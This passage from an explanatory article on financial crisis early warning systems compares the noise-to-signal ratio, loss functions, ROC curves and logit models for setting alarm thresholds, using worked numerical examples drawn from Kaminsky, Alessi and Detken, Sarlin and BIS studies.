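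For banking crises, however, Kaminsky centred the 24-month window on the start of the crisis, so it covered the 12 months before and the 12 months after. She reasoned that the first bank closures often do not look systemic at the time and that the worst comes later. A signal six months after the first closures therefore counts as correct, although it comes too late to warn of the start of the crisis and may warn only of its worst phase. Because the windows differ, the noise-to-signal ratios for banking crises are not directly comparable with those for currency crises.

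*Assessing Financial Vulnerability*, by Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, added five countries, which brought the totals to 29 banking and 87 currency crises. These are some of their results, as Reinhart and colleagues report them.

| Indicator | Currency crises: ratio | Signals followed by a crisis | Banking crises: ratio | Signals followed by a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.22 | 62% | 0.35 | 24% |
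| Stock prices | 0.46 | 48% | 0.46 | 23% |
| Money multiplier | 0.59 | 39% | 0.46 | 18% |
| Broad money relative to reserves | 0.51 | 42% | 0.84 | 11% |

Reinhart and colleagues conclude that banking crises are harder to predict than currency crises, mainly because a signal raises their probability by fewer percentage points. Much of this difference arises because banking crises are rarer. Stock prices have the same noise-to-signal ratio for both kinds of crisis, yet 48 percent of their signals were followed by a currency crisis and only 23 percent by a banking crisis. The real exchange rate and broad money relative to reserves, however, have worse ratios for banking crises.

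Adding five countries to the original 20 barely changed the ranking of the 15 indicators. Reinhart and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking would hold for countries outside the sample, but this is weak support because the original ranking was based on 20 of the same 25 countries.

They also tested annual data. The current account balance relative to GDP, which was not among the original 15 indicators, had a ratio of 0.41 for currency crises, better than every monthly indicator except the real exchange rate. For banking crises, short-term capital inflows relative to GDP had a ratio of 0.38. Liliana Rojas-Suarez applied the signals approach to individual banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. In the results that Reinhart and colleagues reproduce, the spread between a bank's lending and deposit rates had a ratio of 0.28. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, a central measure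 in bank regulation, had a noise-to-signal ratio of 2.86, which made it much worse than random signals at identifying weak banks.

### Do percentiles over-warn for calm countries?

In 1998, the economists Jason Furman and Joseph Stiglitz applied the method to the Asian crisis and found some successes but many false alarms. They discounted even the successes because, as Berg and Pattillo report the argument, percentiles are biased towards predicting crises in countries whose indicators have been stable. A modest currency appreciation would be unremarkable in Argentina, but in a historically calm Asian economy it could fall in the most extreme tenth of the record. The method might therefore have warned about Asia only because the region's indicators had been stable.

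Berg and Pattillo find this unconvincing. They reply that a doctor looking for signs of illness may well ask whether a patient has lost weight, rather than how the patient's weight compares with a standard chart, an analogy they credit to Stiglitz. They consider the question empirical, and report that the model did not systematically over-predict crises in the calmer countries in their sample.

Estimates for 1996 from Berg and Pattillo's version of the composite index also count against the objection that calm countries set off the alarm too easily. If that were so, Thailand and Indonesia should have had high crisis probabilities, but both stayed below 17 percent throughout the year, while Brazil, with a far more turbulent history, was consistently above 30 percent.

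The objection is stronger for countries that rarely have crises. A threshold that flags the most extreme tenth of months produces about 31 signals in any country with 26 years of monthly data. If the country had one crisis, at most 24 of those signals can be correct, and if it had none, all of them are false. A sample made up mostly of countries that have had crises will understate this problem. The doctor analogy does not address it, because a percentile threshold would flag a healthy patient as often as a sick one.

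## Why minimizing the noise-to-signal ratio misplaces the threshold

Choosing a sensible threshold requires weighing the harm of taking unneeded precautions after a false signal against the harm of being unprepared for a crisis that was not signaled. The noise-to-signal ratio includes neither harm. Kaminsky and her co-authors chose the percentile with the lowest ratio, which makes signals as reliable as possible regardless of how many crises go unsignaled.

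### The lowest ratio gives the most reliable signals

Let p be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. A share ph of all months are pre-crisis months with a signal, and a share (1 − p)f are tranquil months with a signal. The probability of a crisis after a signal is therefore

P(crisis given signal) = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

Dividing the top and bottom by ph, and writing NSR for the noise-to-signal ratio f/h, gives

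P(crisis given signal) = 1 / [1 + NSR × (1 − p)/p]

Moving the threshold does not change the base rate, so the threshold with the lowest ratio is also the one whose signals are most often followed by a crisis. For the real exchange rate, a ratio of 0.19 and a base rate of 29 percent give a 68 percent probability of a crisis after a signal, which agrees with Kaminsky's figure of 39 percentage points above the base rate.

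The ratio depends on the hit rate only relative to the false-alarm rate. An indicator that catches 60 percent of pre-crisis months with a 20 percent false-alarm rate has the same ratio as one that catches 3 percent with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If only one month exceeds an extreme threshold and a crisis follows, the ratio is zero, the best possible score. *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2017) cites earlier findings that the ratio leads to such "corner solutions", which miss a high share of crises when crises are rare.

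The thresholds Kaminsky reported were less extreme but still missed most pre-crisis months. *Cross-Country Empirical Studies of Systemic Bank Distress* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2005) examines the three monthly indicators with the lowest ratios for banking crises: the real exchange rate, share prices and the money multiplier. These gave no signal in 73 to 79 percent of pre-crisis months, while their false-alarm rates were only 8 to 9 percent.

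### Putting a price on each error

The invented indicator from the first section gave 120 correct and 160 false signals over 1,000 months, of which 200 were pre-crisis. Suppose a much more extreme threshold for the same indicator gives 10 correct signals and 4 false ones.

| | Looser threshold | Extreme threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct signals (A) | 120 | 10 |
| False signals (B) | 160 | 4 |
| Missed pre-crisis months (C) | 80 | 190 |
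| Hit rate | 60% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 0.5% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Crisis probability after a signal | 43% | 71% |

The extreme threshold is more than three times as good by the noise-to-signal ratio. To compare the harm from errors, we can count each false signal as 1 and each missed month as some multiple of that. Always warning produces 800 false signals and no missed months, while never warning produces 200 missed months and no false signals.

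| Policy | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 5 | A miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Extreme threshold | 194 | 954 | 1,904 |
| Looser threshold | 240 | 560 | 960 |
| Always warn | 800 | 800 | 800 |

If a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, the extreme threshold, which has the better ratio, produces a loss of 954, compared with 560 for the looser threshold. The extreme threshold is then even worse than warning every month. When the two errors count equally, it has the lowest loss of the four policies, and it continues to beat the looser threshold until a miss counts about 1.4 times as much as a false alarm.

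The best indicator in the original study, the real exchange rate, does poorly by the same arithmetic. In 1,000 typical months from Kaminsky's sample, about 290 would be pre-crisis months. With a hit rate of 27 percent and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.19, the indicator would give about 78 correct signals and 36 false ones, and would miss 212 pre-crisis months. If a miss does more harm than about three false alarms, that is worse than warning every month. No finance ministry would warn every month, because people would stop listening, but a threshold that does worse than constant warnings is too strict for anyone who weighs misses that heavily.

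### Warning when the crisis probability is high enough

Suppose that a policymaker knows the probability q that a crisis will begin within the signal window. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss, and let correct signals and correct silence cost nothing. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and staying silent has an expected cost of qm. Warning is cheaper when

qm > (1 − q)c, or q > c/(c + m)

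The threshold is 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6, or about 17 percent, if a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, and 50 percent if the two errors are equally harmful.

The rule depends only on the months that a change of threshold adds or removes, whereas the ratio averages over all signals. In the example, moving from the extreme threshold to the looser one adds 266 signals, of which 110 (41 percent) are correct. These extra signals are less reliable than the original 14, so they worsen the ratio, but they are still worth having because 41 percent is well above one-sixth. In the 720 months below the looser threshold, the crisis probability is 11 percent, which is too low to justify a warning.

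Sarlin and von Schweinitz derive the same rule for a whole distribution of probabilities. They give misses a weight µ and false alarms a weight 1 − µ, so µ = m/(c + m). If g(q) describes how often each probability occurs and λ is the threshold, the expected loss is

L(λ) = µ ∫₀^λ q g(q) dq + (1 − µ) ∫_λ^1 (1 − q) g(q) dq

The first integral covers misses, which occur only below the threshold, and the second covers false alarms, which occur only above it. The derivative with respect to λ is g(λ)[µλ − (1 − µ)(1 − λ)], which is zero at λ = 1 − µ. Since g(λ) only multiplies the bracket, the best threshold does not depend on how common high or low probabilities are. Sarlin and von Schweinitz trace the argument to the decision theory of Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage around 1950.

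The rule also shows what costs a given threshold implies. Berg and Pattillo tested thresholds of 50 and 25 percent on the composite index. The first suits a policymaker for whom a miss costs the same as a false alarm, and the second suits one for whom a miss costs three times as much. In Kaminsky's table of probabilities, an index between 1 and 2 meant a 22 percent chance of a currency crisis, so a policymaker with a threshold of one-sixth should warn whenever the index exceeds 1. Since Kaminsky dropped every indicator with a ratio of 1 or more, a single signal from any remaining indicator would be enough. If misses and false alarms cost the same, the policymaker should wait until the index reaches about 9.

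All this assumes the estimated probabilities are right. If the estimate is 20 percent in months when the true risk is 5 percent, the rule will produce too many alarms. Most researchers have instead searched past data for the threshold with the lowest total cost. Sarlin and von Schweinitz criticize this practice because the resulting thresholds are unstable.

### Loss functions and usefulness

A loss function adds up the costs of missed crises and false alarms, weighted by how much the policymaker minds each. Detragiache and Demirgüç-Kunt (1999) made an early proposal of this kind in *Monitoring Banking Sector Fragility*, where they estimated the probability of a banking crisis from several variables at once. They argued that a monitoring system could be tailored to how the decision maker weighs the two errors, and that it could serve as a preliminary screen to save on precautions.

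Bussiere and Fratzscher wrote down a loss function for currency crises in which every signal has a cost, including correct ones, because acting early is expensive even when a crisis is on its way. In the notation used here, with N for the total number of months, it is

L = θ × C/(A + C) + (1 − θ) × (A + B)/N

where θ is the weight on missed crises. They describe the first term as a joint probability, which would be C/N, but the losses they plot are far too large for that and fit the share of pre-crisis months missed. With θ = 0.5, the looser threshold in the example has a loss of 0.34 and the extreme one 0.48, against 0.50 for always or never warning.

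Bussiere and Fratzscher then searched for the best combination of probability threshold and signal window.

| Weight on missed crises (θ) | Best threshold | Best window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78% | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 20% | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 14% | 24 months |

The same model, fitted to the same countries, can thus trigger an alarm at 14 percent or at 78 percent depending on who is using it. Policymakers who worry more about missing crises also prefer a longer window because fewer crises go undetected, even though it produces more alarms.

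The version that Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, proposed counts only false signals as a cost:

L = θ × C/(A + C) + (1 − θ) × B/(B + D)

They also asked how much better a system does than no system. A policymaker who never warns has a loss of θ, and one who always warns has a loss of 1 − θ, so they defined usefulness as

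usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − L

With θ = 0.5, the looser threshold has a usefulness of 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The extreme threshold has a much lower noise-to-signal ratio, but its usefulness is only 0.50 − 0.48 = 0.02, so it is hardly better than ignoring the indicator. Alessi and Detken regard a ratio below 1 as necessary but not sufficient, because the error rates may still be unacceptable or the gain over ignoring the indicator may be trivial.

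They applied this to booms in share and property prices in 18 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. They tried to predict only costly booms, defined as those after which economic growth over three years fell at least 3 percentage points short of potential. Of the 45 booms they could classify, 29 were costly. Global measures of private credit and of narrow money, each relative to GDP and its trend, were the most useful of 89 indicators over a wide range of θ, but only for policymakers with fairly balanced preferences. An indicator adds little for policymakers who care almost entirely about misses or almost entirely about false alarms, because they can simply warn all the time or never warn.

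### Adding the base rate

A θ of 0.5 is not neutral between a miss and a false alarm, because it gives equal weight to the error rates rather than to individual errors. In the example, one missed month raises the miss rate by 1/200 and one false signal raises the false-alarm rate by 1/800, so a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm. If only 5 percent of months were pre-crisis months, the same θ would make a miss count 19 times as much, with no change in the policymaker's preferences.

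Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, corrected this by including the base rate, so that the weight µ applies to individual errors:

L = µ × C/N + (1 − µ) × B/N

Always or never warning, whichever is better, has a loss of min[µp, (1 − µ)(1 − p)]. Relative usefulness is the share of that loss that a system saves. When a miss costs five false alarms, µ is 5/6, and the calculation for the looser threshold is:

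- loss with the indicator: 5/6 × 0.08 + 1/6 × 0.16 = 0.093
- loss from always warning, the better alternative: 1/6 × 0.80 = 0.133
- relative usefulness: (0.133 − 0.093)/0.133 = 30 percent

This is the same reduction as in the cost table, where the total was 560 for the looser threshold and 800 for always warning. The extreme threshold has a relative usefulness of −19 percent.

If missed crises and false alarms are weighted equally, the looser threshold also has a negative score, −20 percent, because never warning produces a loss of only 200. Sarlin concluded from two well-known systems that a model is useful only to policymakers who are more concerned about the rare pre-crisis periods. His measure can also weight some observations more heavily, so that missing a crisis in a large economy counts for more than missing one in a small economy.

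In a comment with the same title, Alessi and Detken (2014) objected that Sarlin's approach is not robust to small changes in the preference weight and is hard to use for policy. They recommended keeping the simpler function. In the example, the looser threshold saves 40 percent of the loss at µ = 0.80 but is 10 percent worse than always warning at µ = 0.90. The problem grows as crises become rarer. Few officials could say whether their own µ is 0.95 or 0.98, but with a base rate of 5 percent and the same hit and false-alarm rates, the higher weight turns a saving of 40 percent into a loss of 23 percent.

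Much of this sensitivity comes from the scale on which µ is measured. A µ of 0.95 means that a miss costs 19 false alarms, and 0.98 means that it costs 49, which is hardly a small change. Asking officials for the cost ratio directly would make that plain. Sarlin and von Schweinitz also show that the two functions differ only by a constant factor, and so choose the same threshold, if

θ = µp / [µp + (1 − µ)(1 − p)]

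A five-to-one cost ratio in the example corresponds to a θ of 0.56. The choice between the functions is therefore mostly about how to ask for preferences. Sarlin's function has an advantage when a model produces probabilities, because its best threshold is 1 − µ, while the best threshold under the simpler function also depends on the base rate, which researchers must estimate from a small number of crises.

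### What can be said for the ratio

The noise-to-signal ratio lets a researcher publish thresholds without asking anyone how bad a missed crisis would be. This is convenient for an international body whose members would give different answers, but it does not make the threshold neutral. Anyone who prefers the extreme threshold in the example to the looser one is acting as though a missed crisis is less than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not they would agree with that.

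The better defence is that false alarms not only prompt unnecessary precautions but also make people less likely to believe the next alarm. Suppose that ministers ignore any indicator whose signals are wrong more than half the time. The looser threshold, with a false-alarm share of 57 percent, would then prevent nothing. The extreme threshold has a false-alarm share of 29 percent, so ministers would listen to it, and its 10 correct signals could be useful. Sarlin and von Schweinitz allow for this in their simulations with a µ of 0.2, which they justify by the cost of public announcements and the loss of reputation. This value gives a false alarm four times the weight of a miss and raises the probability threshold to 80 percent.

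But credibility is a reason to give false alarms more weight, or to limit the false-alarm share, and then catch as many crises as that allows. It doesn't justify choosing the most reliable threshold, because a system that almost never warns also loses credibility. After 1997, critics faulted the IMF for failing to identify vulnerable countries. The weight on false alarms should also depend on the audience. A public warning can frighten investors and embarrass the institution that issued it, while a confidential signal that prompts staff to examine a country more closely takes some staff time. For a screen of the kind that Detragiache and Demirgüç-Kunt proposed, c is small and the threshold should be low.

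### What misses and false alarms actually cost

Banking crises can be very expensive. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache put the eventual cost of Mexico's bank rescue after 1994 at almost 20 percent of GDP. For the crises of the early 1990s, Alessi and Detken cite estimates of 21 percent of GDP for Finland, 22 percent for Italy and 11 percent for Sweden. Not all crises damage the economy this much. The failures of American savings and loan associations in the 1980s left taxpayers with a large bill but had negligible macroeconomic effects.

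These figures overstate the cost of a miss, because a warning would not have prevented all the damage. Suppose a crisis costs 20 percent of GDP, early action would avoid a quarter of this, and the action costs 0.5 percent of GDP whether or not a crisis is coming. A false alarm then costs 0.5 percent, and a miss costs the avoidable 5 percent less the 0.5 percent saved by not acting, or 4.5 percent. The threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5), or 10 percent. If early action could avoid only a twentieth of the damage, the threshold would be 50 percent. The case for a low threshold depends as much on whether governments can act effectively on a warning as on how bad crises are.

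Counting by month also overstates how much errors matter. Bussiere and Fratzscher point out that missing one month matters less if the model signaled in other months before the crisis, and that many false alarms are merely early. Their 12-month model signaled in about 70 percent of the months in the year before a crisis and about 45 percent of the months in the year before that. The earlier signals count as false alarms, but a government that acted on them might have benefited from the extra time.

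Bussiere and Fratzscher think misses usually do more harm than false alarms, since output losses, unemployment and poverty are worse than unnecessary precautions. Alessi and Detken, who worked at the European Central Bank, thought central bankers typically minded false alarms more than misses, which means a θ below 0.5. A central bank that has missed a boom can still cut interest rates and lend freely after the bust, but one that ends a boom because of an alarm faces public anger and cannot prove a crisis would have happened, even if the alarm was correct. Alessi and Detken added that the financial crisis then under way might have raised the average θ.

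These views can be reconciled because one concerns the harm to society and the other the harm to the institution, which bears little of the damage from a missed crisis but much of the blame for a false alarm. A central banker with a θ below 0.5 may also still consider a missed month worse than a false signal. With a base rate of 20 percent, a θ of 0.4 makes each missed month count as 2.7 times as bad as a false signal. Both pairs of economists treat θ as a free parameter rather than estimating it, so their work shows how the threshold should change with preferences but not what those preferences should be.

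In *Comparing the Performance of Logit and Probit Early Warning Systems*, the IMF economist Comelli (2014) studied currency crises in 29 emerging markets from 1995 to 2012. He found that the performance of logit and probit models could depend heavily on how a crisis was defined, and he recommended a definition that identifies more crises, even at the risk of false alarms. Central Banking's *Bar should be lowered for early warnings on currency crises* reported this as advice that warning systems should flag more crises.

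Comelli's advice is about which past events to count as crises, and it bears on the alarm threshold only indirectly. A broader definition classifies more months as pre-crisis, which tends to raise the estimated probabilities, so a fixed threshold such as 20 percent will produce more alarms. But the events it adds are milder, and missing one does less harm on average, which is a reason for a higher threshold under the c/(c + m) rule. A policymaker who mainly fears severe crises would do better to keep the strict definition and lower the alarm threshold.

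## Judging an indicator across all thresholds with ROC curves

Researchers can use a loss function to choose a threshold only after someone has decided how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. Without that decision, they can still compare indicators by scoring each one at every possible threshold. The usual tool is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) traces the name to the analysis of radar signals in World War II.

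### Drawing the curve point by point

Suppose an indicator had the following values in 15 country-years, five of which came shortly before a crisis.

- Pre-crisis years: 16, 12, 9, 7, 2
- Tranquil years: 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1, 0, −2, −5

With the threshold above 16, the indicator never signals, so both rates are zero and the curve starts in the lower left corner. As the threshold falls one value at a time, each pre-crisis year it reaches moves the curve up by 20 percentage points, and each tranquil year moves it right by 10. At −5 the indicator signals in every year, and the curve ends in the upper right corner.

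| Signal at or above | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio | Loss if a miss costs 3 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20% | 0% | 0 | 12 |
| 12 | 40% | 0% | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 7 |
| 7 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 9 |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 0.60 | 6 |
| −5 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 10 |

The curve is a staircase, so the area under it is a sum of rectangular strips. Each tranquil year adds a strip one-tenth wide, and the height of the strip is the hit rate at that point. The heights are 0.4 once, 0.6 once, 0.8 four times and 1.0 four times. They add up to 8.2, so the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.82.

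Counting pairs gives the same AUC. There are 50 ways to pair a pre-crisis year with a tranquil one. The pre-crisis values 16 and 12 are higher than all ten tranquil values, 9 is higher than nine of them, 7 than eight and 2 than four, so the pre-crisis value is higher in 41 of the 50 pairs, or 0.82. The AUC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis period scores higher than a randomly chosen tranquil one, with ties counting half. A perfect indicator has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. An indicator that falls before crises has an AUC below 0.5, and it works better as a warning the closer its AUC is to 0.

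The curve of a useless indicator runs along the diagonal, where the two rates are equal and the noise-to-signal ratio is 1. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* recommends keeping only indicators whose ratio stays below 1 over their entire range. The curve of such an indicator stays above the diagonal everywhere between the two corners.

### Where the noise-to-signal ratio falls on the plot

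A straight line from the lower left corner to a point on the curve has a slope equal to the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018) point out in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* that this slope is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio. Minimizing the ratio therefore means finding the steepest such line. If the curve gets steadily flatter from left to right, the steepest line runs to the point nearest the corner, which corresponds to the strictest threshold available.

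Minimizing the ratio selects a milder threshold only where the curve has a bump, meaning that the most extreme values were less reliable than slightly milder ones. With few crises in the data, such a bump can easily be due to chance. The curve for the table above has no bump at the start, and thresholds of 16 and 12 tie with a ratio of zero, even though the threshold of 12 catches twice as many pre-crisis years.

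A loss function depends on the slope of the curve itself. Suppose a slightly lower threshold raises the hit rate by Δh and the false-alarm rate by Δf. With m as the cost of a miss, c as the cost of a false alarm and p as the base rate, the change saves mpΔh and costs c(1 − p)Δf. It is worth making until the two are equal, which happens where

slope of the curve = Δh/Δf = (c/m) × (1 − p)/p

The right-hand side is the cost ratio times the odds against a crisis. In the example the odds are 2 to 1, so if a miss is as bad as three false alarms, the required slope is 2/3. Between thresholds of 12 and 7, the curve rises 40 points while moving 20 to the right. That average slope of 2 exceeds 2/3, so lowering the threshold to 7 is worthwhile. Between 7 and 2, the curve rises 20 points while moving 40 to the right, and a slope of 0.5 is too low to justify going further. If a miss is as bad as five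 false alarms, the required slope drops to 0.4 and the best threshold is 2. A threshold of 12 is best only if a false alarm is considered at least as bad as a miss.

Drehmann and Juselius (2012) derive the same condition from the costs of crises and regulation in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, a draft written at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). In the earlier example, a false alarm costs 0.5 percent of GDP and a miss costs 4.5 percent. With those costs and a base rate of 20 percent, the required slope is 4 × 0.5/4.5, or 0.44. A useless indicator's curve has a slope of 1 everywhere, so a policymaker with these costs and no better indicator should always take the precaution. Drehmann and Juselius observe that this amounts to a minimum standard, such as a permanent capital requirement for banks.

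Aldasoro and colleagues still minimise the noise-to-signal ratio, but only among thresholds that catch at least two-thirds of crises. On the plot, this means choosing the point at or above a height of 66 percent that has the steepest line from the corner. In the example, that point corresponds to a threshold of 7. The two-thirds minimum keeps the chosen point out of the corner, but it is itself a judgement about how many missed crises are tolerable.

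### The credit gap and the debt service ratio

The published version of the BIS evaluation, Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, starts from what a policymaker needs from an indicator besides accuracy. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis list three requirements:

- **Timing.** The signal must come early enough for a policy to take effect. Banks have a year to comply with a higher capital buffer under Basel III, for instance. The 2012 draft adds that a signal more than five years ahead is too early, because booms are popular and support for precautions wears away.
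- **Stability.** An indicator should not flip on and off as a crisis approaches, since officials usually wait for a trend before they act.
- **Interpretability.** Officials tend to ignore forecasts that they cannot understand, which favours simple indicators.

To check timing and stability, Drehmann and Juselius calculated a separate AUC for each of the 20 quarters before a crisis. Their draft covers 27 economies from about 1980, with 25 banking crises, and leaves out the two years after each crisis began. It compares the credit-to-GDP gap (how far the ratio of private credit to GDP is above its long-run trend) with the debt service ratio (the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments). The other two indicators are economic growth and property prices relative to trend.

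| Indicator | AUC, five-year window | 95% band | AUC in single quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.93 | 0.89–0.96 | Around 0.80; highest (0.84) in the second year before a crisis, lowest (0.75) in the fifth |
| Debt service ratio | 0.91 | 0.83–0.97 | Close to 0.90 one quarter before, then lower the further ahead |
| Property price gap | 0.80 | 0.69–0.91 | Best two to three years before; uninformative just before |
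| GDP growth | 0.75 | 0.66–0.82 | Mostly no better than chance |

The five-year figures are too high to take at face value. If every pre-crisis quarter counted once, the AUC for the whole window would be an average of the quarterly AUCs, and values between 0.75 and 0.84 cannot average 0.93. The draft probably counts a crisis as caught if the indicator signalled in any of the 20 quarters before it, while counting each tranquil quarter separately. Under that rule, an indicator that was just a new random number each quarter would have an AUC of 20/21, or 0.95. (With a false-alarm rate of f, the chance of at least one signal in 20 quarters is 1 − (1 − f)²⁰, which averages 20/21 over all values of f.) Smooth indicators like the credit gap gain much less from having 20 chances to signal, but a useless indicator can still score well above 0.5.

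Drehmann and Juselius attribute much of the performance to the flexible window, and call the result for GDP growth essentially an artefact of that window. The quarterly figures are more believable. An AUC of 0.80 means the credit gap is higher in the pre-crisis quarter in four out of five random pairs of one pre-crisis quarter and one other quarter.

The published article also finds that the credit gap performs best at longer horizons and the debt service ratio at shorter ones. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared six indicators for 26 countries between 1980 and 2012, and put the changeover at about two years before a crisis. The other indicators often failed the stability test. Such instability can be misleading. For example, property prices tend to slow or fall in the last year before a crisis, and an official could easily take this for a welcome correction.

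The credit gap is weaker on interpretability. The BIS paper *Aggregate debt servicing and the limit on private credit* (2024) argues that credit-based indicators lack clear theoretical foundations and need statistical adjustments, and it proposes the debt service ratio as a measure with a basis in theory.

### Choosing a cutoff and testing one model against another

Candelon, Dumitrescu and Hurlin (2010), in *How to evaluate an early warning system*, took their methods from credit scoring, which banks use to rate borrowers. They criticized earlier researchers on currency crises for fixing the probability cutoff arbitrarily, usually at 25 or 50 percent, and for declaring one model better than another because its noise-to-signal ratio was lower, without testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

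They choose the cutoff using sensitivity, the hit rate, and specificity, the share of tranquil periods without a signal. Lowering the cutoff raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so they pick the point where the two are equal. In the invented example, this happens at a threshold of 7, where both are 80 percent. The rule can't choose a cutoff that always or never signals, but it ignores the harm from missed crises and false alarms, so a country where crises are ruinous gets the same cutoff as one where they are mild.

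They also discuss a related measure, the Youden index, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is highest where the slope of the curve is 1, and maximizing it is the same as setting θ to 0.5 in Alessi and Detken's loss function. This also gives 7 in the example, though the two rules can disagree on other curves.

Candelon and colleagues then apply three tests to decide whether one model really forecasts better than another. The DeLong test compares two AUCs by dividing their squared difference by its estimated variance, which accounts for the AUCs being correlated because both models are tested on the same months. They warn that this test is likely to have little power in small samples. The Diebold–Mariano test compares the average squared errors of the predicted probabilities. It does not work when one model is an extended version of the other, so they use a test by Clark and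 West in that case.

They tested the framework on six Asian and six Latin American countries from 1985 to 2005. The best model was a logit that included share prices and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which both reflect what investors expect. At its cutoffs, it correctly classified more than 67.9 percent of pre-crisis months and 61 percent of calm ones in each of the 12 countries. However, each country had its own cutoff, and most had only a few crises to base it on.

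A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Huynh and Uebelmesser (2022) found that adding political indicators to a crisis model raised its in-sample AUC from 0.8911 to 0.9088, a small but statistically significant difference. The larger model correctly ranks about 18 more of every 1,000 pairs of crisis and non-crisis observations.

### What the area leaves out

The AUC covers thresholds that no ministry would use. In the invented example, 0.48 of the total area of 0.82 comes from false-alarm rates above 50 percent, at which officials would be on alert in most tranquil years. Drehmann and Juselius defend using the full area because nobody knows the costs. They cite simulations by Drehmann in which realistic assumptions were compatible even with policymakers who care almost entirely about one kind of error. This is a fair reason not to discard half the plot in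 advance, but weighting every false-alarm rate equally is still a choice, so the AUC is not neutral.

Two indicators with the same AUC can suit different people. A hypothetical second indicator catches 20 percent of pre-crisis years before its first false alarm, 80 percent at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, and all of them at 30 percent. Its AUC is also 0.82. If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, the second indicator's lowest loss is 3, compared with 6 for the first. Someone who minds false alarms twice as much as misses would do better with the first.

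A partial AUC counts only the area within a chosen range. For false-alarm rates up to 20 percent, the largest possible area is 0.20, and the first indicator has 0.10 and the second 0.04. The partial area separates the two but favours the first, which is the wrong choice for anyone more concerned about missed crises than false alarms. The choice of range should therefore be based on the relative costs of these errors rather than habit.

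The AUC also does not depend on the base rate. If there were 100 tranquil years instead of 10, with the same spread of values, the ROC curve and its area would not change, but an official would receive ten times as many false signals. A precision-recall curve would change, because it plots precision, the share of signals that are correct (1 minus the false-alarm share), against recall, which is another name for the hit rate.

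| Signal at or above | Recall | Precision, 10 tranquil years | Precision, 100 tranquil years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 60% | 75% | 23% |
| 7 | 80% | 67% | 17% |
| 2 | 100% | 45% | 8% |

The highest point on a precision-recall curve is the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, because a crisis most often follows a signal there. The rest of the curve shows policymakers how much precision falls with each additional hit. But a useless indicator's precision equals the base rate, which is 33 percent in one column and 5 percent in the other. The area under a precision-recall curve therefore means little when samples or signal windows differ, whereas the area under a ROC curve at least has the same benchmark everywhere.

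Aldasoro and colleagues overlook the base rate, as Reinhart and colleagues did. They report that the household debt service ratio signals about 70 percent of crises with a noise-to-signal ratio of roughly 20 percent, and describe this as one false call for every five correct ones. If one quarter in ten were pre-crisis, that ratio would mean 1.8 false signals for each correct one.

The number of crises limits the precision of any AUC, however many months of data there are. When Aldasoro and colleagues restricted their indicators to a common sample, they had 19 crises, 12 of them connected with the global financial crisis. As a rough guide, if each crisis counts as one independent observation and tranquil observations are plentiful, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.92 for an AUC of 0.80. If the 12 related crises count as a single event, only eight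 observations remain and the interval widens to 0.62 to 0.98. Most of the differences between indicators in the BIS comparisons would fit inside that wider interval. Aldasoro and colleagues also tested the years before and after 2000 separately and report that the findings held up. However, they could test the household debt service ratio on only six crises before 2000, and it crossed its threshold before four of them.

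Individual bank failures also come in waves, but they are far more common than systemic crises, so an ROC curve for predicting them is based on many more events. *Failing Banks* (2025) uses the AUC to measure how well signs of insolvency and reliance on less stable funding predict which banks will fail. It re-estimates its model each year, using only data up to that year to predict later failures.

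## Single-indicator thresholds compared with crisis probability models

The signals approach gives each indicator its own threshold, so a country with several bad readings but no extreme one sets off no signal. A probit or logit model combines the indicators into one estimated probability of a crisis within the signal window, so the user needs only one threshold, on that probability.

### From several indicators to one probability

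A logit model multiplies each indicator by a coefficient and adds up the results:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Since z can be any number, the model converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(crisis) = e^z / (1 + e^z)

A z of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, −2 gives 12 percent and 2 gives 88 percent. Researchers fit the model by finding the coefficients that make the recorded crises and calm periods most likely. A probit works the same way but uses the normal distribution to convert z to a probability. *Leading indicators of balance of payments crises*, a review published by the Bank of England, calls the choice between logit and probit "purely arbitrary" because the two curves differ mainly in their tails. Comelli found that the two models forecast about equally well out of sample in his 29 emerging markets.

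In the following invented example, x₁ is currency overvaluation and x₂ is the ratio of broad money to reserves. Both are percentiles of the country's own history, from 0 to 1, and z = −5 + 3x₁ + 3x₂. The signals approach would set each indicator's threshold at the 90th percentile.

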